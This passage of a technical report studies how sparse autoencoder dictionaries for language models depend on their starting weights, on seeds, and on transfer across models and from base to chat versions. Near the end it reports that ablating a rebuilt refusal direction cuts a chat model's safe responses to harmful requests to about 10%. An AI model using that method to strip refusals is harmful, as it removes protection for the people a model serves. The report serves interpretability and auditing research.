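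Tang and colleagues' example of two concepts sharing a latent, described at the start of the report, is also a spurious fixed point, this time for an SAE. The two concepts are equally common and never occur together. The one live latent has encoder direction (1, 1) and decoder direction (½, ½), so it reconstructs both concepts as (½, ½).

The error, meaning the activation minus the reconstruction, is (½, −½) for the concept on (1, 0) and (−½, ½) for the one on (0, 1). Each error has a squared length of ½, so the total loss is 1.

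The live latent's value is 1 in both cases, so the gradient for its decoder direction is proportional to the sum of the two errors, which is zero. The gradient for its encoder direction is also zero, because the decoder direction's inner product with each error is ½·½ − ½·½ = 0. The dead latent gets no gradient either. Every gradient is therefore zero, although a dictionary with one latent per concept would have a loss of zero.

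Tang and colleagues call this a partial minimum, because changing only the encoder or only the decoder can't reduce the loss as long as the same latents stay active. No change to the live latent would reduce the loss, because a single latent can't get it below 1. The live latent can even rotate to one of the concepts without changing the loss. The dictionary is stuck because the other latent is dead. In Schnass's experiment, the extra copy corresponds to the dead latent.

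The blend is stable only if the two concepts matter equally. Suppose the concept on (1, 0) accounts for 90% of the cases. With the same encoder, the best decoder direction is now (0.9, 0.1). The inner product of this direction with the error is 0.08 for the common concept and −0.72 for the rare one, so training strengthens the latent's response to the common concept and weakens its response to the rare one. The latent ends up representing only the common concept, and no latent represents the rare one. The total loss still falls from 0.18 to 0.10, so the training curve would not show that the rare concept was lost.

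Tang and colleagues state a theorem that a partial minimum exists for every way an encoder can group concepts into shared latents. The 90% case suggests that the theorem needs an extra condition on how common the concepts are. For rare concepts, disappearing may be a bigger problem than staying blended.

In a warm start, the shared latent could come from a smaller model that has one direction where the larger model has two. For example, the smaller model might represent only "changing my answer", while the larger one separates being persuaded by a good argument from giving in to pressure. The inherited latent would respond to both. If the other latents were dead or already in use, training could leave it responding to both or turn it into a latent for whichever was more common. Tang and colleagues don't discuss transfers between models, so this reading of their example is also an inference.

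### What the gradients allow

Real dictionaries have thousands of live latents, and the gradients determine which of them can learn a new concept. Let $e_i$ and $d_i$ be the encoder and decoder directions of latent i, $z_i$ its value, and $r=x-\hat x$ the error on an activation x. The reconstruction loss is $\|r\|^2$.

Suppose latent i is active and we change its encoder direction by a small vector δ. Its value changes by δ·x, so the reconstruction changes by (δ·x)$d_i$ and the loss by about −2($d_i$·r)(δ·x). Changing the decoder direction by δ instead changes the reconstruction by $z_i$δ and the loss by about −2$z_i$(r·δ). The gradients are therefore

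$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial e_i}=-2\,(d_i\cdot r)\,x,\qquad\frac{\partial L}{\partial d_i}=-2\,z_i\,r$$

Training moves each direction a small step against its gradient. An L1 penalty would add a multiple of x to the encoder gradient, but this doesn't affect what follows.

All the encoder directions of a dictionary transferred to Pythia-160m start in a 512-dimensional subspace. The encoder gradient is proportional to the whole activation vector, and the activations use all 768 dimensions, so a single update can move the encoder directions out of that subspace. The decoder directions move along the error, which includes everything the transferred dictionary couldn't reconstruct. The rank limit can therefore disappear with the first update.

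The slanted concept from the transfer section shows the process. On its activation, (1.41, 0, 1.41), the inherited latent on (1, 0, 0) takes the value 1.41 and leaves an error of (0, 0, 1.41). With a learning rate of 0.05, one training step changes the latent's decoder direction to (1, 0, 0.2). The encoder direction doesn't change in this step because the old decoder direction was perpendicular to the error. The new decoder direction isn't perpendicular to the remaining error, so the next step changes the encoder direction to about (1.03, 0, 0.03). The latent now reads from the third dimension, which the map between the models had deleted.

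This removes the rank limit but doesn't give the new concept its own latent. The inherited latent has started to drift towards the new concept but still has to represent the old one, so it begins to blend the two.

Inactive latents get no gradient, so in a TopK dictionary with 64 active latents out of 32,768, each token updates only one latent in 512. A latent can therefore learn a new concept only if it is already active on some tokens that contain that concept, so dead latents cannot learn one.

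A random start has an advantage because some latent is likely to respond at least weakly to every concept. Among 32,768 random encoder directions in 768 dimensions, the closest one to any given direction has a cosine of about 0.15 with it. In a transferred dictionary, no latent initially responds to a concept whose direction lies entirely outside the inherited subspace, so latents that are active for other reasons have to learn to represent it.

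Training may also separate two blended concepts if a spare latent responds even slightly to one of them, because that latent then gets a gradient. A TopK rule or a threshold can prevent this by setting the weak response to zero.

### Do trained SAEs get stuck in the same way?

The classical results don't carry over directly to SAEs. Classical algorithms search for a new code for each signal, whereas an SAE computes all its codes with a single encoder trained alongside the dictionary. Schnass's signals also have random signs, which help unwanted terms cancel, while SAE latents are never negative.

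*Sparse Coding and Autoencoders* (2017) studies a setting closer to SAEs and proves that for ReLU autoencoders with enough latents, the expected gradient is very small in a region around the true dictionary. Training that reached this region would therefore slow down. But gradients also vanish in Tang and colleagues' example, so a small gradient isn't evidence that a dictionary is correct.

*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) reports that trained SAEs fail in a much less orderly way than Schnass's algorithm. The artificial data had 256 concepts in 64 dimensions, with up to about eight present at a time. Plascencia made some concepts appear only together with a particular partner, because theory for two such concepts predicts that the best dictionary merges them. He trained 200 ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, using 20 random starts for each of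 ten settings.

No SAE recovered the full dictionary, and no latent was a clean blend of two concepts. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but the median cosine between a concept and its best latent was only 0.47 to 0.73, depending on the setting. The share of latents that were active was 10 to 28 times as large in the SAEs' codes as in the true codes. Training for twice as long in the best 256-latent setting made almost no difference. Another 3,300 SAEs trained with a more common optimiser also produced no full recoveries or clean blends.

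In that experiment, all 20 random starts within each setting led to the same kind of poor solution. Plascencia did not try starting near the true dictionary, so we don't know whether training would have preserved a good start. The experiment also used the oldest SAE design. TopK SAEs have recovered most concepts in easier artificial tests, so this failure may not apply to them.

SAEs may do worse than classical algorithms partly because the decoder gradient multiplies the error by the latent's value, so a wrong value from the encoder produces a wrong change to the dictionary. Choi and colleagues propose this as a cause of inconsistent dictionaries. Their method searches for better codes and also penalises latents that are active together and point in similar directions, which should discourage duplicates like those Schnass found.

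Better codes don't help much if the dictionary is wrong. In the largest of Choi and colleagues' tests, with 12,288 concepts, searching for the best codes with a trained TopK dictionary left their correlation with the true concept strengths at 0.02. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* also finds that the directions in SAE dictionaries are substantially wrong and that replacing the encoder after training doesn't fix them. So a transferred encoder, which starts out badly matched to the larger model, might do lasting damage to the dictionary early in training, though nobody has tested this for a warm start.

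Two papers also give more general reasons to expect that training can stop at many different points. *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (2025) argues that the SAE loss probably has more poor local minima than the loss of the alternative it proposes, and proves that the gap is large in a simplified case. *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes differences between seeds to separate regions of equally low loss. Neither result implies that a smaller model's dictionary is an especially bad place to start.

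### Which concepts are at risk?

A rough calculation shows which concepts training is likely to rescue. Suppose a scale-only concept appears on a share p of tokens with strength s, and the closest inherited latent has a cosine of c with it. If that latent does the best it can, it still leaves an average squared error of

$$p\,s^2\,(1-c^2)$$

If giving a concept its own latent would lower the loss only slightly, training puts little pressure on the dictionary to form one.

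| Concept | p | s | c | Reduction in loss, in millionths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, strong, no overlap | 1% | 1 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Common, half strength | 1% | 0.5 | 0 | 2,500 |
| Common, high overlap | 1% | 1 | 0.9 | 1,900 |
| Rare, strong, no overlap | 0.001% | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Rare, half strength, high overlap | 0.001% | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Training is fairly unlikely to miss a common, strong concept that is unlike anything in the smaller model. Missing it causes a large error on many tokens, and every latent active on those tokens gets a gradient from that error. This holds even if the concept lies entirely outside the inherited subspace, as long as a live latent is available to represent it. Common concepts that overlap with an inherited latent are at moderate risk, because they still leave a sizeable error but may end up blended with what that latent already represents.

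The concepts most at risk of being missed are rare, account for little variance and overlap with an inherited latent. Rarity and low variance make a concept hard to learn from any starting dictionary. Choi and colleagues, for example, found that SAEs recovered artificial dictionaries less well when some concepts were much rarer than others. A warm start adds the problem of overlap, because the inherited latent explains part of the new concept from the first step.

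Even after a concept gets its own latent, overlap could lead to absorption, in which the inherited latent stops detecting some examples of the concept it was inherited for. Shi and colleagues review a proof that absorption can lower the sparsity penalty without changing the reconstruction.

Giving in under pressure fits the high-risk description fairly well. It is probably rare in ordinary training text, and it happens only after an objection, so latents for objections and changed answers would already be active. The amount of variance it accounts for is unknown.

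## How much does the starting point decide what a dictionary learns?

In theory, the starting weights can decide which concepts a dictionary includes, especially rare ones. Chen and colleagues did not compare their finished dictionaries, so the closest evidence on how often this happens with real language models comes from training the same SAE twice on the same data with different seeds. Any difference between the two dictionaries then comes from their starting weights.

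### Changing only the seed

Paulo and Belrose ran this experiment in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained two TopK SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on the output of Pythia-160M's sixth MLP (the part of a layer that processes each token separately). They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both.

The latents of two SAEs come in unrelated orders, so Paulo and Belrose first paired them with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared only if both runs gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. By this rule, the two dictionaries shared 42% of their latents. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

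Adding more seeds only slowly reduced the share of latents that appeared in just one dictionary. With nine dictionaries for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary still had no match in any of the other eight. The curve that best fitted this decline levelled off above zero.

The overlap between seeds fell when a dictionary had more latents or allowed more of them to be active at once, and it rose with longer training. Smaller models also had more overlap, but the Llama dictionaries were much larger than the others, so it is hard to separate the effect of model size from that of dictionary size. The seed mattered most for large dictionaries on large models, where a warm start would save the most compute.

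Paulo and Belrose also tested whether the unshared latents were interpretable. A language model wrote an explanation of each latent from examples, then used it to guess which of 200 passages activated the latent. The average accuracy was 0.72, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. Latents found in more runs scored higher, but many found in only one run also scored well. One of these responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and scored 0.87, though its cosine similarity with its partner in the other dictionary was only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a single run probably misses a number of interpretable features.

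But a high interpretability score is weak evidence that the language model represents the concept. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. Some of the SAEs' latents also had high interpretability scores, but very few reappeared in SAEs trained with a different seed.

### Which latents come back?

Gerasimov and colleagues measured how often each individual latent reappears across training runs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on layer 7 of GPT-2, again with the same data in the same order. For each latent in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries contained a latent whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that latent's own. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Roughly half the latents reappeared in at least 95% of them, and about a tenth in at most 5%.

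The unstable latents, which seldom came back, activated on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, which nearly always did. Switching off unstable latents also harmed the reconstruction and the model's next-token predictions far less than switching off stable ones, even though the researchers switched off four times as many to allow for the difference in frequency.

The two groups also differed in content. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of explanations for unstable latents and 11% for stable ones. The word "phrase" appeared in 4% of explanations for unstable latents and 32% for stable ones. A typical unstable latent might respond to words beginning with "Tro", and a typical stable one to expressions such as "no longer".

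So the seed mostly affects latents that matter little for the average token. That is reassuring for many uses of a dictionary, but less so for auditing, because a latent for a rare kind of deception would also have little effect on ordinary text.

Song and colleagues show how agreement between independent runs varies with frequency in TopK SAEs for Pythia-160M. They paired latents across runs and averaged the pairs' cosine similarities.

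| Activations per million tokens | Latents | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4 to 54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| above 26,700 | 33 | 0.96 |

A latent for a concept that appears on one token in 100,000 would be in the group that averages 0.74. The standard deviation in that group is 0.30, so some of its latents recur almost exactly and others have no real match.

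A shortage of latents may explain the pattern. In an artificial test with ten groups of concepts and far too few latents for all of them, Song and colleagues found that the number of latents a group received grew roughly as its frequency to the power 1.4, so a group ten times rarer than another got about 1/25 as many. When a group of rare concepts has only a few latents, the starting weights strongly influence which of those concepts get one.

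When Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries for longer, up to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable latents fell quickly at first, then settled at about 8%.

### Is the concept missing or only divided differently?

When a latent from one dictionary does not reappear in a second, the second may lack the concept, or it may describe the same part of the activation space with different latents. Gerasimov and colleagues think the latter explanation is often right. The decoder directions of these unstable latents occupied fewer dimensions than those of stable ones. The main dimensions from one run also accounted well for the unstable latents of another, even though the individual latents did not match.

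They reproduced the effect on artificial data with 100 concepts in 32 dimensions. Eighty concepts each had their own direction, and the other 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs trained from every seed recovered the 80 almost perfectly. Latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the runs agreed fairly well on the region those latents covered.

This evidence can't show whether a particular concept is missing. In GPT-2, the unstable latents effectively spanned 59 to 65% of the 768 dimensions, or about 450 to 500, and even a random direction would have around 60% of its squared length inside a subspace that large. A free choice of axes within the plane also doesn't fully explain the artificial result. Twenty latents spread around a plane would nearly always have a neighbour within 46 degrees, close enough to count as a match. The reappearance rate was only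 a quarter, which suggests that few latents covered the plane or that many mixed it with other directions.

The distinction may not matter much to someone reading latents one at a time, because they would also miss a concept spread over several latents.

### Why one study reports 30% and another 75%

The main figures differ partly because the researchers studied different models and partly because they counted different things. Two rows below concern the residual stream, the vector to which each layer of a transformer adds its output.

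| Study | Activations | Latents | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, MLP output | 131,000 | Same partner by encoder and decoder, both cosines at least 0.7 | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, MLP output | 32,768 | The same | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, residual stream | 16,384 | Any decoder partner with cosine at least 0.7 | 75% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M, residual stream | 16,384 | Average cosine of paired decoder directions | 0.80 |

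The gap shrinks when the models and dictionaries are similar. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained dictionaries with 32,768 latents on a version of Pythia-160M. At layer 7, 57% of the latents reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, so the average reappearance rate was at least 55%. That minimum is 13 percentage points above 42%, much less than the 45-point gap between 75% and 30%.

Part of the remaining gap probably comes from the stricter matching rule. Both teams found that requiring one-to-one pairs makes almost no difference. Requiring the encoder directions to match too can exclude many more latents, because an encoder direction depends on what else is in the dictionary. It has to respond to its own concept without responding to others that overlap with it. Many pairs were also near the cutoff. In the dictionaries that Paulo and Belrose compared, latents with the same partner in both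 pairings had an average cosine of 0.72.

The two kinds of matching can give different results, so *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports the share of latents with a close decoder match and the share whose encoders also match. It excludes latents whose encoder and decoder directions are nearly perpendicular, since these have usually collapsed during training.

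These figures give a baseline for judging warm starts, although none of them measures the share of the model's concepts that a dictionary contains. By the strict rule, a warm-started dictionary for Pythia-160M that shared 42% of its latents with one trained from scratch would differ from it no more than a second dictionary trained from scratch would.

### Starting from latents chosen for their stability

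Seeds vary the starting point at random, but Gerasimov and colleagues also chose starting dictionaries deliberately, which is closer to a warm start. They pooled the latents of many GPT-2 dictionaries, removed near-duplicates and estimated how often each remaining latent reappeared across runs. They then built new dictionaries of 16,384 latents from the most reproducible latents, the least reproducible ones, or a uniform sample of the pool, and trained each briefly on about 2 million tokens.

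The dictionary built from the most reproducible latents reached almost the same explained variance as a normally trained SAE, and the one built from a uniform sample did about as well or slightly worse. The dictionary built from the least reproducible latents stayed far behind and did worse than an SAE trained from random weights on the same 2 million tokens.

Starting from learned latents can therefore be worse than starting from random directions. One likely reason is that the least reproducible latents are concentrated in fewer dimensions and leave out most of the common structure, whereas random directions are spread evenly. A smaller model's dictionary should avoid the worst of this problem, since it includes latents for the common concepts that both models share. But it also doesn't cover the dimensions that the stitch leaves out.

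The experiment was too short to show how long a bad start lasts. It used two million tokens, only 0.2% of the billion in a normal run, and a longer run might have closed the gap. In a further test, the researchers trained a dictionary whose latents were all fairly reproducible at the start, and some became less reproducible. Training had moved those latents to directions that were useful for reconstruction but that other runs did not always find. This is mildly encouraging for warm starts, because it means that some latents do leave a good starting position when another direction fits the data better.

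### How far can a latent get from its start?

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to worry that latents move very little during training. The researchers trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. After 5% of the training steps, one SAE had reached an explained variance of 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end, but most of its decoder directions were still close to their random starting positions. The researchers suggest that SAEs may undergo lazy training, in which a network greatly reduces its loss through small adjustments to its initial weights.

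To test this, they limited how far the decoder directions could move. After every training step, they pulled back any direction whose cosine similarity with its starting direction had fallen below 0.8. They did not limit the encoder. These SAEs still reached an explained variance of 0.79, compared with 0.85 for SAEs without the limit. Their latents were also almost as interpretable, with an average score of 0.88 compared with 0.90.

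A cosine of 0.8 allows a rotation of about 37 degrees. If a latent starts with a cosine of a with some concept and rotates straight towards it, its final cosine with the concept is

$$0.8\,a+0.6\sqrt{1-a^2}$$

A typical random latent starts nearly perpendicular to the concept, so a is close to 0 and the latent can reach a cosine of 0.6 with it. The closest of 73,728 random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions has a cosine of about 0.09 with any given concept, so it can reach 0.67. The table shows the same calculation for the other limits that Korznikov and colleagues tried.

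| Lowest cosine allowed with the start | Explained variance | Closest possible cosine with a given concept |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| 1.00 (completely fixed) | 0.43 | 0.09 |

As Korznikov and colleagues emphasise, the limited latents have essentially no chance of lining up exactly with a given concept. But 0.67 is far above chance and only just short of the 0.7 that counts as a match between dictionaries. The result shows that a dictionary can reach an explained variance of 0.79 when hardly any of its latents could match a concept's direction by the usual rule. It doesn't show that training an SAE teaches it nothing, because the latents were still free to learn a good part of a concept.

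Normal SAEs probably don't stay this close to their starting weights, and the seed experiments provide a way to check. Suppose two latents from different seeds each move towards the same concept and stop at a cosine of 0.67 with it. The rest of each latent comes from its own random start, and the two starts are unrelated, so the cosine between the latents is only about 0.67 × 0.67, or 0.45, which is too low for a match.

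For two latents to match at a cosine of 0.7, each needs a cosine of about 0.84 with the direction they share. Even the random starting latent closest to that direction would have to rotate by more than 50 degrees to reach that threshold, leaving it with a cosine of at most about 0.62 with its start. Yet Gerasimov and colleagues found that in TopK dictionaries with 65,536 latents for the same layer of Gemma 2 2B, 48% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the runs. Nearly half of each dictionary must therefore have moved well beyond the limit that Korznikov and colleagues imposed.

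Lazy training may still describe the early part of a run, or the latents that don't come back. A latent that rarely activates gets few updates, so it has less chance to move away from its starting direction, which in a warm start comes from the smaller model.

### Warm-started latents rotate less

Chen and colleagues measured this movement in their 32,768-latent dictionaries for Pythia-160m by comparing each latent's decoder direction at the start and end of training, excluding dead latents. Warm-started latents generally kept a higher cosine similarity with their starting directions than randomly started ones did. Chen and colleagues conclude that a warm start places latents closer to their final values, so training doesn't have to find them again.

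Anchoring predicts the same observation. If an inherited latent starts 20 degrees from a concept in the larger model and rotates all the way to it, its final cosine with its starting direction is 0.94. If another starts 70 degrees from the nearest concept that has no latent, rotates 20 degrees toward it and gets stuck, that cosine is also 0.94, but the latent is still 50 degrees from the concept, at a cosine of 0.64. The cosine with the starting direction therefore can't distinguish a latent that had little distance to cover from one that stopped early.

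Comparing how far warm-started and randomly started latents rotate doesn't show whether the warm-started ones got stuck. Even the best-placed random latent has to rotate about 80 degrees to reach a given concept, and warm-started latents could rotate much less than that whether or not many of them got stuck.

Comparison with dictionaries trained from scratch could help separate the two explanations. If the warm start is a good one, latents that barely moved should reappear in a dictionary trained from scratch about as often as equally frequent latents from one such dictionary reappear in another. If anchoring kept them in place, they should reappear less often. Both explanations could hold in the same dictionary. Latents for grammar and common words probably start in nearly the right place, while inherited latents with no clear counterpart in the larger model are probably the most likely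 to get stuck. An average over all latents would mostly reflect the first group.

### Methods that make runs agree

If the starting point has too much influence, researchers can change the SAE so that different starts lead to similar dictionaries. Gerasimov and colleagues found on GPT-2 that even the choice of activation function affects how similar they are.

| SAE type | Average active latents | Explained variance | Latents in at least 95% of runs | Latents in at most 5% of runs |
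|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.83 | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.88 | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.89 | 52% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.86 | 62% | 5.3% |

ReLU SAEs agreed most but reconstructed worst. Paulo and Belrose also found more agreement with an L1 penalty than with TopK, and suggest that TopK's abrupt cutoff makes training runs more likely to settle in different local optima. But Song and colleagues found that TopK SAEs agreed most on Pythia-160M. Their ReLU dictionaries contained many latents that rarely activated, which lowered their average agreement. Unlike the other two teams, they had also tuned each design for agreement.

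Wang and colleagues, who designed the ordered SAE, change the loss instead. Their SAE has to reconstruct each activation using only its first latent, its first two, and so on:

$$\sum_{\ell}p(\ell)\,\big\|x-\hat x_{1:\ell}\big\|^2$$

Here $\hat x_{1:\ell}$ is the reconstruction from the first ℓ latents, and p(ℓ) is the weight given to each length. The most useful latents have to come first, so two runs can't order them differently. On Gemma 2 2B, with 4,096 latents, this improved agreement between runs for the early latents. Somewhere between the first 1,024 and the first 2,048 latents, agreement fell below that of a similar design that orders latents only in a few large groups, and the average over the whole dictionary was also lower. The method therefore helps least with the late latents, which contribute least to reconstruction and would probably include any rare concept.

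*Aligned Training* removes some of the freedom between the encoder and the decoder. If an activation lies exactly along a latent's decoder direction d, the latent reconstructs it perfectly only if its encoder direction e satisfies e·d = 1 (leaving out bias terms). In ordinary SAEs, many latents have an inner product near zero and tend to be hard to interpret. Aligned training computes each encoder direction from a free vector a so that the condition always holds:

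$$e=a+\frac{1-a\cdot d}{\|d\|^2}\,d$$

In TopK dictionaries with about 65,000 latents for Gemma 2 2B, this made runs with different seeds more similar throughout training. It also left almost no dead latents, so it could be useful for warm starts, which tend to inherit dead latents.

A stitch should roughly preserve the condition. The inner product of a transferred latent's two directions is $e^{\top}P_\downarrow P_\uparrow d$, which equals $e \cdot d$ if mapping a vector from the smaller model up and then down leaves it unchanged. Chen and colleagues found that this round trip raised the smaller model's next-token loss by less than 1% for all three of their model pairs. A small dictionary trained with aligned directions should therefore still be close to aligned after the transfer, although nobody has tried it.

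Another approach restricts decoder directions by building them from examples in the training data. These archetypal SAEs succeeded on vision models, but Gerasimov and colleagues could not get them to reconstruct GPT-2's activations competitively. There is also doubt about why separate runs of archetypal SAEs agree. *Aligned Training* cites companion experiments by the same researchers in which the runs agreed because they all started from the same cluster centres, which k-means had found in the data.

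### Runs can agree and still be wrong

That criticism applies to warm starts. If several runs begin from the same smaller model's dictionary, they may agree because they all kept features from it. Something similar may have happened with Gemma Scope, whose developers told Paulo and Belrose that they had used the same random seed for every SAE in the collection. Another team had successfully matched latents between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 using those SAEs, and Paulo and Belrose think the shared seed probably helped.

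Runs can share errors even without a shared start. Wang and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 100 concepts in 80 dimensions. Ordinary TopK SAEs trained from different seeds had an average cosine of 0.57 with each other, but only 0.48 with the true concepts. If two latents have cosines of a and b with a true direction and their errors are unrelated, their cosine with each other is about ab, which is smaller than either. The SAEs were instead closer to each other than to the true concepts, so they must share some errors. Chance matches are unlikely to explain this, because they raise both scores.

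Agreement between runs can also understate how correct a dictionary is. The ordered SAEs in the same test scored 0.66 for agreement with each other and 0.81 for agreement with the true concepts. When Song and colleagues gave SAEs 160 latents for 80 concepts, the corresponding scores were 0.77 and 0.95, because different runs used their spare latents differently. Song and colleagues propose using agreement between runs as a practical lower bound on correctness when the true concepts are unknown. That bound fails for the ordinary SAEs in Wang and colleagues' test, which agreed with each other more than with the true concepts.

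A shared warm start could make the problem much worse. Take the earlier example of three equally common concepts and a dictionary with two latents, where the smaller model lacks the third concept. Suppose each run trained from scratch represents two of the three concepts at random. Two such runs have on average two thirds of their latents in common, and the chance that five runs all miss the third concept is 1 in 243. Five runs that start from the smaller model's dictionary have all their latents in common, so they score higher on agreement even though every one of them misses the third concept.

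Starting each run from a different small dictionary would not solve this. Those dictionaries might divide up the smaller model's activations differently, but none could contain a latent for a concept the smaller model doesn't represent. At least some runs therefore have to start from scratch.

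## What do dictionaries reused across layers, checkpoints and fine-tuned models miss?

Few researchers have built a larger model's dictionary from a smaller model's, but many have reused dictionaries across smaller changes, such as from a base model to its chat version, from one layer to the next, or from one checkpoint to the next in a training run. Some apply the old dictionary unchanged. It can't gain latents that way, so it misses anything the second model adds unless its existing latents happen to cover it. Others train the old dictionary further on the new activations, which is a warm start without the change in model size.

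### A base model's dictionary on a chat model

Developers make a chat model by fine-tuning a base model to follow instructions and hold conversations. In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained separate SAEs on the base and chat models of three such pairs, using a middle layer and web text each time. They then tested each base model's SAE on the matching chat model's activations. The table gives explained variance on the chat model. A negative number means the SAE did worse than using the average activation as the reconstruction.

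| Chat model | Tokens scored | Its own SAE | Base model's SAE | Base model's SAE, trained further |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | without outliers | 0.69 | 0.61 | – |
| Mistral 7B | all | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | without outliers | 0.76 | 0.59 | – |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | all | 0.76 | −1.60 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 1 2B | without outliers | 0.79 | −14.99 | – |

The outliers are tokens whose activations have extremely large norms, such as the marker at the start of a text. They make up less than 1% of tokens, but the base model's SAE reconstructs them so badly that they dominate the average.

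Excluding outliers, the base SAE raised Mistral's next-token loss by 0.10, compared with 0.08 for the chat model's own SAE. For Qwen, the base SAE explained much less variance than the chat model's own SAE but raised the loss by less (0.24 compared with 0.43). A dictionary can therefore be better on one of the two usual measures and worse on the other. Transfer failed completely for Gemma 1, which Kissane and colleagues attribute to an unusually large difference between the weights of its base and chat versions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) Transfer Across Base and Finetuned Language Models?* also concludes that transfer depends on the model and on how it was fine-tuned.

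In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) repeated the test on Gemma 2 9B, using responses the chat model had written. The base model's SAEs raised the loss only slightly more than SAEs trained on the chat model, but the gap in unexplained variance was larger. They speculate that chat training mostly reweights existing features and also adds some new ones that have little effect on next-token prediction. If so, a base model's dictionary would miss the new features with little increase in loss.

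*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of changing the model from the effect of changing the text. They trained SAEs with 65,536 latents on six base models, using 2 billion tokens of pretraining text. Switching from pretraining text to conversations raised unexplained variance by about 5%, and switching to the chat model as well added only 2 to 3%. Most of the extra error came from unfamiliar text. SAEs trained on the chat models and on conversations still did about 9% better, with a quarter as many training tokens.

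### Does chat training add concepts?

None of these scores would reveal a concept that only the chat model represents. Galichin and colleagues argue that there may be few such concepts, because chat training mostly changes when existing concepts are active, which they call feature drift.

To test the idea, they ran each base model and its chat version on the same text and kept only the tokens where the two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. These were about 13 to 17% of tokens, depending on the layer. They then divided the base SAE's error on the chat activation by the distance between the two activations:

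$$\text{ER}=\frac{\text{MSE}\big(x_{\text{chat}},\,\text{SAE}(x_{\text{chat}})\big)}{\text{MSE}\big(x_{\text{chat}},\,x_{\text{base}}\big)}$$

The ratio was between 0.3 and 0.7, so the base SAE reconstructed the chat activation better than the base activation approximated it. Of the latents active in either the base or chat model, only 10 to 50% were active in both, which is 18 to 67 shared latents when each model has 100 active per token.

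These results support feature drift, but they don't rule out new concepts. On the selected tokens, the SAE's squared error was still 30 to 70% as large as the whole change that chat training made.

Galichin and colleagues review other research, which gives mixed evidence on whether fine-tuning adds new concepts. Base models already contain a direction for backtracking, which training for reasoning amplifies. But crosscoders trained on a base model and its fine-tuned version have latents for tool use and apologies that seem specific to the fine-tuned model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) use crosscoders to follow how concepts shift or emerge during fine-tuning. The title of their paper, *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, indicates that the sparsity training can itself create artefacts, so a latent that looks specific to the chat model is only a candidate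 for a new concept.

### Refusal as a test case

Refusal is a useful test because chat models refuse harmful requests and base models mostly don't. Earlier research found that a single direction controls refusal. Researchers compute it by subtracting a chat model's average activation on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones. Removing the direction prevents refusals, and adding it causes them even for harmless requests.

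Galichin and colleagues tried to rebuild this direction for Gemma 2 2B from the base model's dictionary. They chose the latents whose activation in the chat model rose most on harmful requests, then looked for the best combination of those latents' decoder directions. With 64 latents, the combination had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the true refusal direction, so it captured about 26% of that direction's squared length.

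The rebuilt direction was enough to control the chat model's behaviour. Removing it cut the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, as much as removing the true direction did. Adding it made the model refuse about half of harmless requests. When the researchers instead chose 64 latents by their activation in the base model, only five were also in the original set, and the resulting direction had much weaker effects.

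So the chat model seems to build at least part of refusal from directions that the base model already had. An auditor using the base model's SAE could still miss refusal, since no small group of its latents came close to the refusal direction. The experiment used only that SAE, so it can't show whether one trained on the chat model would have a single latent for refusal.

The training text may matter even more than the model. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, a follow-up by Kissane's team, compared two SAEs trained on the same Qwen chat model with 400 million tokens each, one from web text and the other from conversations with chatbots. On conversations, explained variance was 0.75 for the web-text SAE and 0.81 for the conversation SAE. The difference was much larger for refusal, where it took more than 32 latents from the web-text SAE to rebuild the refusal direction better than one latent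 from the conversation SAE.

The closest latent in the web-text SAE seemed to respond to any mention of harm, including words like "bomb". The conversation SAE had a latent that was active just before refusals. The researchers suggest that harmful requests are so rare in web text that a dictionary with about 32,000 latents gains little from having a latent for them.

They also trained SAEs on the base version of Qwen. The base model's SAE trained on conversations reconstructed the refusal direction better than the chat model's SAE trained on web text. They trained only one SAE for each combination of model and dataset, so they could not rule out that the random seed affected the result.

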